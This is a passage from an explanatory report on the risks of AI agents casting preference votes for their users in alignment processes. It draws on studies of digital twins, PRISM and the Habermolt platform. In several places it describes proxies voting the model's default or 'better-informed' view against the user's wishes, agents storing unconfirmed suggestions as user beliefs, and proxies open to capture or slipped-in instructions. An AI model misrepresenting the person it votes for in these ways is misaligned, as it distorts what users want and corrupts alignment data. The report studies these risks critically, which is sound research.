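# Risks of AI agents casting preference votes for their users in alignment processes

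## How preference votes shape AI models, and what changes when an agent casts them

AI alignment means making an AI model behave as people want it to, which partly involves asking them what they want. Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer, have them rate and rank answers, or put written principles to a vote. They use the results to train the model or to set its rules. Any such procedure is an alignment process, and each choice counted in it is a preference vote.

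So far, people have been expected to cast these votes themselves. Personal AI agents, programs that run on a language model and act for a user, could cast them instead. An AI proxy is an agent that casts a preference vote or states an opinion in the name of a particular person. Proxies could let far more people take part in far more decisions than anyone has time for. They could also misjudge their users, and many could make the same mistakes because they would run on the same few models. How much harm that would do depends on how votes affect model behaviour.

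### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people vote for the answer they prefer in each pair. The developer uses these votes to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Because the reward model extends the pattern to answers nobody compared, voters see only a tiny part of what their votes affect.

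Many reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In training, the developer starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make those votes most probable. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A. The best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Now suppose that 20 of the 40 people who prefer B let agents vote for them, and the agents pick A. The count becomes 80 to 20 even though nobody's preference has changed, and the lead rises to 1.39, more than three times as large.

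Rankings fit the same scheme, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. Some comparisons come from paid participants and some from volunteers. On LMArena, visitors choose between two answers before learning which models wrote them. The site shares some of the votes with developers and tests models before their release, according to its *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*.

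Ratings record how strongly people favor or oppose something. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One of the paper's scoring rules multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 6 from 16 people gets a weight of 12, and the same average from 256 people gets 24. Agents that rated on behalf of absent users would therefore raise a criterion's weight even if they did not change its average.

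### Public votes on principles

People can also vote on the rules themselves. The fullest example is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project carried out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used a version of Polis, an online tool on which people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not act on, which left 275 statements.

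To choose among these statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of agreement in one group by the share in the other. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.723, while one with 100% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.60 and falls below it. If nobody in a group agrees with a statement, the statement scores zero, however small the group is.

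Huang and colleagues kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's list of principles had at the time, and reworded them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that". In this kind of training, a model applies the instructions to pairs of answers, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The resulting model scored about the same as a comparison model, which differed only in its principles, on tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). It showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, so the link between votes and behaviour is still partly inferred.

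Proxies could distort the multiplication rule in a way its designers had no reason to expect, because Polis forms groups from voting patterns. If several hundred agents on one model voted alike, the software might well put them in a group of their own, and that group's votes against a statement could block it despite wide support among everyone else. The rule, which is meant to protect minorities, would then let the model's preferences override those of most participants.

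### What developers accept today

More recent exercises have kept the final decision inside the company. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and proposed changes where the two disagreed. After internal review, it adopted some changes and deferred or dropped others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one input among several, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits company colleagues, several Claude models and external reviewers.

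Anthropic (2026) has also published a survey of 51,993 Americans about hopes, fears and regulation, but respondents did not vote on principles. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops, fewer than trusted any other institution in the survey. This low trust is a reason to want public votes of some kind, whether people or their agents cast them.

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to accept preference votes from users' own agents. The closest example is a proof of concept involving Google DeepMind researchers, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which agents spoke for people in discussions of AI safety budgets.

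Existing channels mostly try to keep agents out. Prolific, which supplies paid participants to researchers, puts each recruit through more than 50 identity and behaviour checks, and its *Product Updates* gives a pass rate of 55%. But a person can solve the puzzle meant to stop bots and then have a model write the answers, as Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study* acknowledges. Models have therefore probably cast some of the votes in existing datasets already. Those votes are not labelled, and the model may have known nothing about the person.

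### Proxies, simulations, judges and advisers

An AI proxy acts for a named person, and the organiser counts its output as that person's. A model can also take part in a vote without being anyone's proxy, and the distinction matters when the model makes a mistake.

A simulated respondent represents a type of person rather than a specific individual. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gives a model a demographic profile and a survey question, then compares the model's prediction with the answers that people matching the profile gave in the organisation's own surveys across 70 countries. A digital twin is a model built from data about one individual to predict what that individual would say or choose. The twin becomes a proxy only when somebody counts its prediction as a vote.

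A model used as a judge doesn't vote on anyone's behalf. OpenAI built one, the Model Spec Ranker, for its 2025 exercise. It ranked the participants' four answers by applying the company's written rules, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also ranks possible responses, and that Anthropic can use these rankings to train later versions. A judge can be biased, and its errors give some idea of the errors proxies would make, but it doesn't misrepresent a person by disagreeing with them.

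When an assistant only advises, the user still casts the vote. Voting guides such as Vote Match in Britain and Stemwijzer in the Netherlands already give simple advice of this kind, and Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, suggests building on them as a first step towards agents that vote. But if a user accepts every suggestion without reading it, the assistant is in effect deciding the vote.

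### The case for AI proxies

Grandi starts with low voter turnout. When Madrid asked its citizens to vote electronically on renovating a major square, 8% of those eligible did so. Turnout is low among fund investors too. A common explanation is that a single vote almost never changes the result, so even a few minutes' effort outweighs the expected benefit. Casting informed votes on many subjects takes even more effort.

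Grandi proposes a "voting avatar", an agent that learns from its owner's conversations, her emails and the votes she casts directly each month. It then votes for her on a daily agenda, which she is free to ignore. In an illustrative short story, the avatar proposes voting against visas for refugees because its owner had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity. A five-minute discussion corrects the mistake. The story portrays avatars favorably, but the mistake is caught only because she checks the proposal.

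César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" has the same core idea. As Anthis and colleagues describe it, each citizen has a digital twin that participates on their behalf. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, likewise gives each citizen a separate agent and lets them decide how much freedom it has and when to step in. In theory, separate agents are safer than a single AI politician that takes input from everybody, because no central system has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

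Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) that proxies could make participation more equal. Less affluent people often vote less, so a process open to whoever turns up gives more weight to affluent people. Equal access to proxies would make it easier for less affluent people to take part. A proxy could also vote without asking when its user's record made the answer clear and ask the user otherwise, so a ballot could have hundreds of items. The Collective Intelligence Project goes further and imagines a representative agent that constantly checks other AI systems working for the same user, provided that people can test how faithfully it represents them and that it defers when it should.

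In alignment, the case for agent proxies is strongest when it rests on the number of questions more than the number of people. A well-drawn sample of 1,000 people already measures opinion on one question to within about three percentage points, so millions of proxies would add little there. But models meet an endless variety of situations. OpenAI says that working out rule changes takes hundreds of thousands of rankings, and each of its participants saw at most 20 prompts. Some questions also need technical training, or depend on private information that a company cannot readily share, as Anthis and colleagues point out. The samples also leave people out, since OpenAI required participants to read English, and Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

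Without a proxy, then, most people would not vote on most questions. A correct vote by a proxy adds one to its user's side, but a wrong vote adds one to the other side, which is worse for the user than not voting. On a question with two options, a proxy therefore helps its user on average only if it is right more than half the time.

Advocates of AI proxies acknowledge several risks. In AI Frontiers, Schneier and Sanders accept that a proxy may misread its user, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They also worry that, because people form their preferences by arguing with one another, those who leave the arguing to agents may lose the ability. Lavi notes that agents would draw their information mainly from digital media, which gives manipulators a direct way to influence them, and that people who bear no responsibility for the consequences may give careless opinions.

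### When many votes beat one

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical basis for the belief that many votes make for a good decision. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. The voters are independent, and each picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is 0.6, a majority of 3 voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the effect reverses and a large group is almost sure to be wrong.

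Independence here means that one voter's mistake gives no clue to whether another voter made it too. Agents that share a model can easily break this condition. Suppose 51 of the 101 voters use agents that all cast the model's default vote, the one it would cast without any information about the user. Those 51 votes are a majority, so the other 50 can't change the result. If the model is right 60% of the time, the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 60%. This is an extreme case of herding, in which votes move together because they share a source, and so carry only as much information as a few independent votes.

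### Votes with no correct answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct, but many preference votes have no correct option. There is a fact about whether a proof contains an error, but not about whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user or give practical advice. Hitzig and colleagues observe that people who judge answers on sensitive topics rarely judge correctness alone; they also weigh, for instance, neutrality against guidance or caution against helpfulness. OpenAI likewise distinguishes mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, from questions on which no single moral answer commands agreement. Many votes involve both kinds of question. In the CoVal study, participants who considered a question about universal basic income wanted evidence from real trials, which an answer can get right or wrong, and also disagreed about whether the answer should take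 a side.

A proxy that knows more than its user improves the result of a factual vote, but in a preference vote its job is to match the user, and it fails if it votes for what it considers sensible instead. It is also unclear whether the proxy should match what the user prefers before giving the question any thought or what they would prefer after discussing it for an hour.

The direction of the proxies' errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 60% of users prefer option A and 40% prefer B. If proxies vote correctly for 80% of each group, A receives 56% of the vote and still wins. Now suppose they vote correctly for every supporter of B but vote B for one in five supporters of A. They now match 88% of all users instead of 80%, but A loses with 48%.

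An agent that predicts the crowd's preferences well may still mispredict its own user's. When Hitzig and colleagues scored answers with one set of criteria per prompt, the higher-scoring answer matched an individual's preference in a little over 60% of comparisons and the crowd's combined ranking in about 75%. An agent voting for one user has to capture the individual tastes that cancel out in the crowd's average.

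Whether an agent's vote can stand in for its user's comes down to five questions:

- Is the proxy accurate, on the facts where there are facts and about its user where there are none?
- Do proxies err together, so that their mistakes pile up on one side?
- Who gains influence, and can a single provider, the company whose model the proxies run on, become pivotal, meaning that a change in its model would change the result?
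- Who can steer the proxies, by wording a proposal cleverly or by capture, which is control of many people's votes through the intermediary that casts or advises on them?
- Who answers for the vote if it goes against the user's wishes?

Trials of AI agents have begun to provide evidence on these points. Older evidence comes from people who delegate to other people, such as investors who follow proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote shares) and members of groups that use liquid democracy, in which each voter can vote directly or give their vote to someone else, who can pass it on.

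## Digital twins of Brazilian voters, and how well a model predicts one person's choices

The simplest way to test how well a model predicts a person's choices is to hide some that the person has already made and have the model predict them. César Hidalgo, who proposed augmented democracy, and two colleagues did this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), using choices that Brazilian voters had made on a website during the 2022 presidential election. The first author's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), gives the study in full and also covers attacks that slip instructions into the text an agent reads.

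### Choices among 67 policies

The website, Brazucracia, showed visitors two policies at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, with a few from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes. In one pair, visitors chose between fighting tax evasion and privatizing state companies. In all, 267 people made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

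The researchers trained on a random half of the participants and tested on the other half. For each choice in the training half, they wrote a one-sentence description of the person (say, a young left-wing man with a degree who lives in urban Rio de Janeiro), followed by the two policies and the one the person picked. They fine-tuned six language models on these examples, adjusting some of each model's parameters to make it more likely to output the policy the person picked. For people in the test half, they gave the models only the description and the two policies.

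The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the test choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70.4% right, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B got about 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller model that served as a benchmark, did no better than a coin toss.

The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people always prefer Bolsonaro's. The rule represents an ordinary election, in which voters have to accept a candidate's whole program. For left-wing participants and Lula's policies, the rule was right 71% of the time, while every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

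So the models had learned something that party loyalty misses. But they had not learned much about individuals, because they were given only six facts about each person: age group, ideology, education, sex, city, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. Two people with the same description got the same predictions. A rule that always picked the more popular policy would have been a harder test than the bundle rule.

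Before fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever policy was listed first. The researchers trained them on both orders to correct this, but afterwards only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time.

The researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times it appeared. They measured how closely a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 people using R², the squared correlation between the two sets of win rates, which is 100% for a perfect match. A 5% sample, about 13 people, scored around 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised the score to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 points. A model that gets more than a quarter of individual choices wrong can therefore still help estimate what a group wants.

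### Twins with more data

All six models are now badly out of date, and later twins use much more personal information. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Because people don't answer a survey identically twice, the team divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On the General Social Survey, an American survey, the twins scored 0.83, against 0.74 for a model that had only demographics, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). On economic games they scored 0.66. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with about 500 answers from each of some 2,000 Americans, reached about 88% of people's own consistency.

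These figures look good partly because the questions resembled what the twins had already seen. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to hiring algorithms. Accuracy was scored by distance, a measure on which even random answers do well. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 gets 0.833.

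| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The default answers the model gives with no personal information account for nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers. Replacing 14 demographic facts with 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy. The full twins' answers were also closer to the default answers than to those of the people they represented.

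The gain from personal data is clearer in the correlations. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their sense of having no control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographics might answer 3 for both. A full twin might answer 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Those answers are just as far off, but they put the two people in the right order. In a vote between two options, however, the right order helps only if each twin also picks the option that person would choose. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions with an obvious socially acceptable answer. Votes on how an AI should behave are often political, have an obvious socially acceptable answer, or both.

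Better base models have not yet solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results from the older GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four models beat a simple demographic lookup table at predicting individual answers to the General Social Survey. On the multi-country World Values Survey, they fell 14 to 22 percentage points below the table when asked for a single answer. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), sorting a person's answers into background, ways of deciding and priorities gave modestly better predictions than using the raw transcript.

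### How a total can be right when many votes are wrong

Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer option A and 40 prefer B. Their proxies vote B for 20 of those who prefer A, and A for 20 of those who prefer B. The total is still 60 to 40, but proxies have voted against the wishes of 40 people. The error in the total is the difference between the number of mistakes in each direction, while the number of misrepresented users is the sum.

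Proxies can match more users' individual preferences while making the total less accurate. Suppose each proxy's only information about its user is that 60% of people prefer A, and it votes A with a probability of 60%. On average, A will get the correct 60% of the vote, but only 52% of users will get the vote they wanted (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If every proxy votes A instead, 60% of users will get the vote they wanted, but A will get 100% of the vote.

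Agents can produce an accurate total without corresponding to real people. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a model invent a varied set of characters, then searched for the weights that made their combined answers match a real survey. On survey questions held back for testing, the weighted characters predicted the public's answers better than agents built from demographic profiles, and they cost about 80 cents a survey. A developer who only wants to know what the public thinks could use a method like this, or ask a sample of people. But a proxy that votes in someone's name also has to predict that person's own choices accurately.

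Errors don't always cancel out in an average, either. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. By their calculation, the twins' average was about as accurate as an average of ten people's answers. Adding more twins would not help much, because they tended to be wrong in the same direction.

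### Faithful to the outcome

A third standard is based on the group's decision. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) count a representative as faithful if the group's outcome is as good for its members as it would have been with the person present. They measure this by the largest gap in participants' expected payoffs between the two cases, across all the decision procedures under consideration.

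They argue that testing whether a proxy copies a person's words is too strict, because the proxy may phrase an objection differently without affecting the decision. They also consider the test too lenient, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

Their experiment used records of 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people. British groups of three to five discussed questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write a participant's critique from the question, that participant's opinion and the draft, then tested them on people and questions the models had not seen.

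In one discussion, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that too severe a tax would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller fine-tuned model agreed with the draft, while the larger one raised the same objection as the participant. A separate model then estimated how strongly each participant would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when fine-tuned models wrote the critiques, even when they replaced everyone in the group, but it fell significantly when the models had not been fine-tuned.

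The result is encouraging but narrow. The models started with opinions the participants had written themselves, and no participant judged the final statements. Replacing one person also had less effect than replacing the whole group, probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. A proxy can therefore pass the test because its user's critique would have had little effect anyway. Jarrett and colleagues propose the models for simulating decisions, not as substitutes for people.

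This weakness is worse in large votes, because a single vote so rarely decides them that a proxy that always voted against its user would look faithful. Testing all the proxies together is more demanding, but if the test only checks which option wins, it still misses the 40 misrepresented users in the example above. Reward-model training is a stricter test because the scores also depend on the size of the majority.

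### What people value in AI answers, and what they reward

Surveys and policy choices are only indirect evidence about votes on AI answers. PRISM, a public dataset, provides more direct evidence. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from AI, then talked with language models and rated the answers.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of these people back two years later to talk to four models and rank them. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and own description of a good AI. GPT-4o identified the person's favorite model in 40% of trials when it read their actual conversations, and in 32% when it held the conversations itself. Chance was 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. For the group as a whole, simulated and human preferences correlated at 0.98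 or higher, though comparing only four models made this an easy test.

The individual results may be poor partly because people's descriptions of what they want leave out much of what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Before their conversations, participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. The length of the answer, which the survey had not mentioned, had the strongest link with their later ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers went with lower ratings. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

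This doesn't mean people were wrong about their own values. Participants did not see answers with cautious phrases as safer, so counting those phrases is a poor way to measure safety. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who said they cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others had found strong in it. Specific comments were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones.

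Personal information hardly improved predictions. A pooled model, which applies the same weights to everyone, put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. The most useful type of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770, while switching to a better pooled model raised it by 1.11 points. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions, and adding demographics with information about AI experience made them worse.

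People's tastes differ, and for length the differences between people were about three-quarters as large as the average effect of length. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their individual tastes. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from personalization when they trained models on people's ratings. On first answers, participants chose a personally tuned model in 31.8% of trials and a model tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. After full conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

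A proxy built from an interview is likely to run into this problem. Interviews tend to draw out general priorities, and "I care about accuracy" is little help in choosing between two answers that both look accurate. A preference for three sentences over three paragraphs would help more. The interviewer should ask about specific features, have the user compare real answers, and hold back some of those choices to test the proxy. The test should compare the proxy with a pooled model that has no personal information. If the proxy predicts the user's choices no better than that model does, its vote is a guess at the majority's opinion, cast in the user's name.

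A personal agent might do better than these studies suggest, since it could learn from months of its user's reactions instead of six conversations. The PRISM answers also came from 2023 models and were only around 50 words long. People may care less for extra length when a typical answer already fills a screen.

### Whose votes go wrong

All six models in the Brazilian study predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers retrained them on data balanced across these groups. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, found that models' predictions often stay close to what is typical of the population. This keeps the average error low but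 makes predictions least accurate for people with unusual views or traits.

An overall accuracy figure can hide such errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how survey respondents voted in three US presidential elections. About 85% of the predictions were correct, but within some groups most of the mistakes were in the same direction, so the predicted Democratic share of the group's vote was wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

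An error of this size could change the result of a public vote on AI principles. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two opinion groups. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81 and passes. If proxies understate one group's support by 10 points, the score drops to 0.72, just below the cut-off, and the statement fails.

Qi and colleagues found no simple fix. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model repeated its mistakes. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. Removing gender from the voter descriptions cut the largest error between gender groups by 42% for Claude, and removing education cut the largest error between education groups by 64%. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%. None of these changes lowered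 overall accuracy, so a provider that checked only that figure would have missed their effects.

Stereotyping is a likely cause of errors in predicting one person's choices. When models answer surveys for real people, the differences between groups in their answers depend more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual, according to *Necessary for What?* (2026). A conservative who supports a higher minimum wage may therefore get a proxy that votes as conservatives usually do.

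### Voting as a better-informed user would

One possible defence of a proxy that disagrees with its user is that it votes as the user would if better informed. For example, a user might prefer the more confident of two medical answers without noticing that it gives a dangerous dose. The user would almost certainly want a proxy that spots the error to vote for the other answer.

The defence is much weaker when a twin and its human differ about values instead of facts, and twins differ from their humans on both. Peng and colleagues' twins knew more than their humans about fees and surcharges, and more often chose the answers that textbooks recommend. They were also more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Someone who learned more about hiring algorithms might come to accept them or dislike them even more. The twin's answer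 could equally reflect a bias from its training.

A user's past choices can't settle what standard to judge a proxy by, because the standard matters when the proxy departs from what the user would have done. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. The study asked Google's Gemini to recommend a party to 6,022 respondents to a German election survey, based on their policy preferences and priorities. When the recommendation differed from a person's vote, the paper does not conclude that the person would have been better off following it, since dozens of other considerations could have mattered to them. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit voting for the far-right AfD, so the record of their votes is uncertain too.

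To test a proxy directly, researchers could record its prediction, have the user study the question and vote, and then compare the two. But somebody has to choose what the user reads, and a one-sided selection could make almost any prediction come true. The test would also take up the time the proxy was meant to save, so it would be practical only for a sample of questions.

Without such tests, a provider could explain away any mismatch as the user's better judgement. A safer rule would let the proxy correct plain factual errors but require it to ask the user whenever new information would reverse the vote their past choices predict.

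## Habermolt, a public platform where agents give opinions for absent users

The digital twins in these experiments only predicted what people would say, but on Habermolt, a public website, an agent's opinion counts as its user's. Each user has an agent that gives opinions and ranks proposals in the user's name, usually while the user is away. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the site during a 2026 research fellowship in South Africa. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions by May 2026. Agents have debated the adoption of AI, employees' ownership of the agents they use, and whether democracy was a bad idea, according to Product Hunt's *Habermolt*.

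### From interview to vote

A new user first chats with the agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns about the user's values in its memory, a free-text document. The agent uses this memory in every discussion, and the user can edit it. A user who cares about a particular discussion can start a longer interview on that topic by sending the agent there.

Agents join other discussions through a "heartbeat", a timer that each user sets. Whenever the timer goes off, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory, without asking the user. Its instructions are to state the user's position in the first sentence, avoid hedging, and say so when the memory gives no clear position.

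Agents can also propose consensus statements. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and these rankings are the preference votes. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head count of the rankings. If the results go in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. Discussions stay open, and the site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent moves it.

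Once a week, a language model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with its memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. The user gets an email about that action, with a link to a page where they can edit the opinion, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

This check can't catch an error in the memory itself. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two other personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored suggestions that users never responded to. Of those that ended up in memory, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed facts. If a Habermolt agent made the same mistake, it might suggest a licensing rule in an interview, get no reply, and record that the user supports licensing. The weekly check would then rate an opinion in favour of licensing as faithful.

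The questions asked in the interview can also influence the user's answer. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

### Opinions that sound alike

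Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. They used software to turn each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is around 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while the 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649.

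In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Almost all the agents had a memory that the researchers counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words. A memory that short may contain nothing on the topic. The agent should then say it has no clear position, but it may give the model's default opinion instead.

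Using other agents didn't reduce the similarity. Some users ran their own agents with OpenClaw, a separate program that can work with different models, and the 107 opinions from these agents had an average similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues presume that a wider range of models produced these opinions. If so, the similarity isn't specific to one model, which would fit the finding in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

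Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinct either. Across 772 opinions, those written from longer memories were very slightly more like the others in their discussion (a correlation of 0.15). The users with long memories may have had more in common. But *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found something similar when seven models answered 100 questions in the role of invented people. A one-sentence description of the person's occupation produced most of the gain in variety, and adding details such as age, race and location reduced variety for three of the models. The user's views on the topic may therefore be more useful in a memory than further background.

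Two opinions that score 0.745 could easily disagree, because answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary whatever position they take. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from the earlier study and found that pairs expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Scores vary with the software and the questions, so this range isn't an exact baseline for Habermolt. The instruction to open with a clear claim probably also makes the opinions more alike.

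The difference between 0.745 and 0.649 is better evidence, but it rests on only 33 interview-based opinions. Users also chose which discussions to be interviewed for, and they may have had more distinctive views on those topics. Many users may also really agree about AI governance, since they all chose to join an experimental AI platform. A fairer test would have each agent write an opinion from memory, then interview its user on the same topic and write another. If the second opinions were more varied and users recognised them more often as their own, the first had probably left out something the users cared about.

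### What the rankings add

Similar opinions affect the result only if they lead to similar rankings, which would be herding. This may well happen, because each agent sees its own written opinion when it ranks the statements, so a generic opinion can produce a generic vote.

The site also pushes the rankings in a common direction by instructing every agent to rank vague statements low. Some users would prefer a broad principle to a detailed rule, and this instruction makes their agents less likely to rank the statements as they would.

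However, the winning statements were fairly vague. Low and colleagues took the opinions from 10 discussions and compared the site's winners with statements produced in nine other ways. Two language models rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy). The site's winners averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Statements written by a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

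The judges also decided, for each agent, whether a statement fitted the user's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement did. The site's winning statements beat the baseline in 62% of clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other, the best result of any method. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the same rankings gave 57% and 88%, so the choice of counting rule made little difference. The judges disagreed widely about the specific statements, which beat the baseline in 26% of verdicts from one judge and 87% from the other. No user took part in this comparison, so it shows how well the statements fitted what the agents had written about their users, including any mistakes.

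### More distinctive choices from a narrower range

Personal information may make an agent's choices less generic without making them more like its user's. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues tested this in *The Basic B**** Effect* (2025), using the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. For each person, they made 50 random pairs of pages and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. They compared a generic agent, given no information about the person, with a personalized agent given the person's age, gender, 10 other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their Facebook posts.

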